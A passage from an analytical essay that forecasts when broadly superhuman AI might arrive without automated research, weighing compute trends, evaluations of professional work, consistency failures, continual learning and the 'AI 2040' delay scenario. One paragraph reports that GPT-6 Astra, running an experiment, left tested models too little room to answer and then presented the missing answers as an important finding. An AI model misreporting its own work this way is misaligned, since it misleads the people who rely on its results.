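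Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model used a central estimate that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improved sixfold a year from 2022 to 2026, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to about 6 × 10^29 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Effective compute would then have to grow another 1.5 million-fold to reach his estimate, which would happen in about 2033 on the trend path, 2036 on the chip-limited path and 2039 on the collapse path.

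These dates are similar to those in the table, but the agreement is weak evidence because Davidson's 10^36 was a judgement informed by Cotra's anchors. If algorithms improve at half the assumed rate, threefold a year in the past and correspondingly less in future, even the trend path would not reach his figure until about 2039.

In April 2025, Erdil gave about a 30% chance that AI could automate all remote work within ten years, with a median of 20 years. He uses the brain to estimate the computing power needed to run AI workers rather than train them, and expects them to need at least as much as the brains of the people they replace. He estimates that all human brains together do about 10^25 operations a second, and calculated that $10 trillion a year could pay for ten times that by 2045.

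Chip production could meet Erdil's requirement sooner. On the trend path, the world would have about 10 billion H100-equivalents in 2035. At 16-bit precision, which halves their speed, they could do 10^25 operations a second, and the total would approach 10^26 by 2040. Erdil's requirement is also for replacing every remote worker at once. A system that beats top experts at everything would be broadly superhuman even with only enough chips to run a million copies.

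Erdil's other argument compares AI companies' revenue with the wages paid for the world's remote work, which he values at $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years at its past growth rate, but he expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% each time revenue doubles. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $131 billion a year would have to grow about 150-fold. It would reach $20 trillion in 2032 at its recent growth of 2.4-fold a year, but not until about 2049 with the slowdown he expects. His forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly growth slows. Slower growth is more plausible if people do all the research, but revenue measures how widely customers use AI, which can lag years behind AI's capabilities.

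### Work that a computer cannot mark

The best evidence against an early date comes from tests of ordinary professional work. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Work at that level still fails, because someone has to find and fix the remaining mistakes.

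The models did worst on open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 ignored the many examples it had and made a cluttered chart.

Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard either. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about equal on ECI, which shows that ECI is a poor predictor of performance on this kind of work.

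Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between easy-to-verify tasks and open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models can often complete enormous software projects if the results are easy to check.

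Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an essay on why the *AI 2027* scenario was unlikely, gives a possible cause. The AI systems that have most exceeded people, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in an environment that contained everything relevant to the task, and most work has no such environment. The essay also says that developers pay for training data that look almost identical to popular benchmarks, so rapid gains on those benchmarks may not reflect general ability. It predicted that AI would become reliable at many more tasks and far better than people at some, such as finding bugs in software, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields.

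The mathematical results of 2026 count against the last part of that forecast but fit the explanation. A proof checker gives a model a complete and exact test of success, much as the rules of Go do. Progress in mathematics may therefore be weak evidence of how soon models will be superhuman at running a hospital.

One reply to this is that open-ended work is improving too. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out and that Fable 5 now succeeds on 15.8%. The odds of success therefore rose about sevenfold, from 1:39 to about 1:5. Two more rises of that size would bring the success rate to about 90%.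 Part of the gain came from better software around the models, which people can keep improving. Epoch AI has also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time.

The other reply is that models can improve quickly at open-ended work even while the gap widens. Suppose the length of checkable tasks that models can do doubles every four months, while the length of open-ended tasks doubles every eight. The length of open-ended tasks they can do would still grow almost threefold a year. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Much of their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about how fast organisations can change, and two of them set out their view on this earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

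The gap matters more on the human-only path than it does today, because compute and algorithms would improve more slowly in the 2030s. A lag of 30 ECI points takes two years to make up at the baseline rate, but it would take nearly five on the trend path after 2030 and about seven on the collapse path.

### Mistakes on easy questions

Even the best models sometimes fail at things most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues built a test of 544 questions of this kind, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all four variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

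These questions overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four attempts. The best models also answered at least one question in every group correctly within four attempts, so they usually have the ability but don't always use it. Consistency varied from under 19% for the weakest model to 92.4% for the strongest, which suggests it improves as models do.

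The weakness in vision is harder to dismiss. Vision accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Surgeons and engineers constantly have to judge what they see, so a model that makes simple visual mistakes, such as miscounting mugs, is not broadly superhuman. But developers have barely begun to train models on the world's video, and in other kinds of everyday reasoning the gap between models and people has almost closed. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and puzzles about ordinary situations, nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's site has since crossed out its claim that people beat every model.

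### Learning on the job

People keep learning on the job, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can take notes and read them later, but it gains deeper skills only when its developer trains another version. Top experts are often ahead because they have spent years with one company, instrument or group of patients, and no amount of general training provides that experience.

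Interconnects says that continually training a model while customers use it is still an unsolved problem, but confidently predicts that developers will solve it. The essay describes control as the harder part, since there would be no time to run the usual safety tests before each change. Teaching models to act in many different real-world settings looks more difficult. The essay predicts that progress there will be more like the slow progress in robotics than the rapid rise of reasoning models.

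Models can partly make up for this with breadth. A developer can collect what thousands of copies encounter in different workplaces and train the next version on all of it, which no human expert could do. If a new version comes out every few months, models might learn each job slowly but learn thousands of jobs at once. This approach works less well for a task that changes every week or for a company that won't share its data.

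Otherwise, people would have to invent a way for models to learn from a few examples. At the past rate of major breakthroughs, there is a good chance of at least one by 2040, but nobody knows whether it would be this one. Failure to invent such a method is the most plausible reason the human-only path would fall short of broadly superhuman AI even with plenty of compute. The systems would then be far better than people at anything they can practise in advance, but mediocre at everything else.

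### Could progress be slow for decades?

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov warns that if AI does not reach crucial thresholds by about 2030, it might take decades to do so. He estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems will grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, when such a system would cost $140 billion. If funding then stops growing, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050, with computing power per dollar improving 1.4-fold a year.

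Somewhat faster growth doesn't change this much. At 1.5-fold a year, the middle case for chip output in the 2030s, another 2,000-fold increase takes nearly 19 years instead of 22. Including better algorithms doesn't help either, because algorithmic progress slows down too. If algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year in the 2030s instead of sixfold, repeating those six years' growth in effective compute takes 18 or 19 years.

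But broadly superhuman AI may not require another increase of that size. Nesov's warning applies only if RL mostly brings out abilities that a model already has and if the largest models of about 2030 still fall short. He wrote in 2025, when there was no public evidence that RL worked far beyond mathematics and programming contests. Since then models have solved open research problems and improved on freelance work, so the first condition looks less likely, though the second is still uncertain. Slow growth would mean a wait of a few years if the models of 2030 are close to broadly superhuman, but the wait could last into the 2040s if they are far from it.

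### AI 2040 and a deliberate delay

In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, but governments delay it until 2040. Superintelligence is a higher standard than broadly superhuman AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, after publishing the scenario, the group forecast that AI able to replace researchers would arrive in 2027.

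AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, who then scale up slowly. Each side also becomes able to destroy the other's computing facilities if the other breaks the agreement. The group recommends this plan and predicts its consequences, but does not expect governments to adopt it. In reality, it thinks companies will probably build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years.

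The 2040 date therefore results from the agreement and is not an estimate of how long human researchers would need. The human-only path suggests that banning automated research would not be enough to delay broadly superhuman AI until 2040 while compute keeps growing. People would reach it between 2031 and 2035 on the trend path, and before 2040 on the chip-limited path. A government that wanted to wait until 2040 would probably also have to limit training runs or chips, unless a collapse in investment limited them first.

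### When models could do the research themselves

AI does not need to be good at everything to automate AI research. A model could do every step of the research better than the best researchers and still be a poor negotiator or unable to learn a new job quickly. Even on the slowest path, such a model could exist by 2034.

From then on, there would be no technical reason for people to do the research. The human-only path would continue only because companies or governments chose not to use their best tools. If AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a developer that gives up its help already needs more than 20 months to make the progress a competitor makes in a year. This delay would grow with every new model.

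Enforcement would also become harder. The same model that writes software for customers could write training code, so restricting access to a few specialised systems would not be enough. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an AI able to replace researchers, and perhaps the model itself. A restriction would then have to apply to anyone with a copy of the model and enough chips to run it.

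On the chip-limited path, the restriction would have to last the five to seven years between the first model able to replace researchers and the first broadly superhuman one. If it failed near the end of that period, automated research would start with better models and far more chips for experiments than it would have had in 2027. The remaining progress could then take much less time than the human-only dates suggest.
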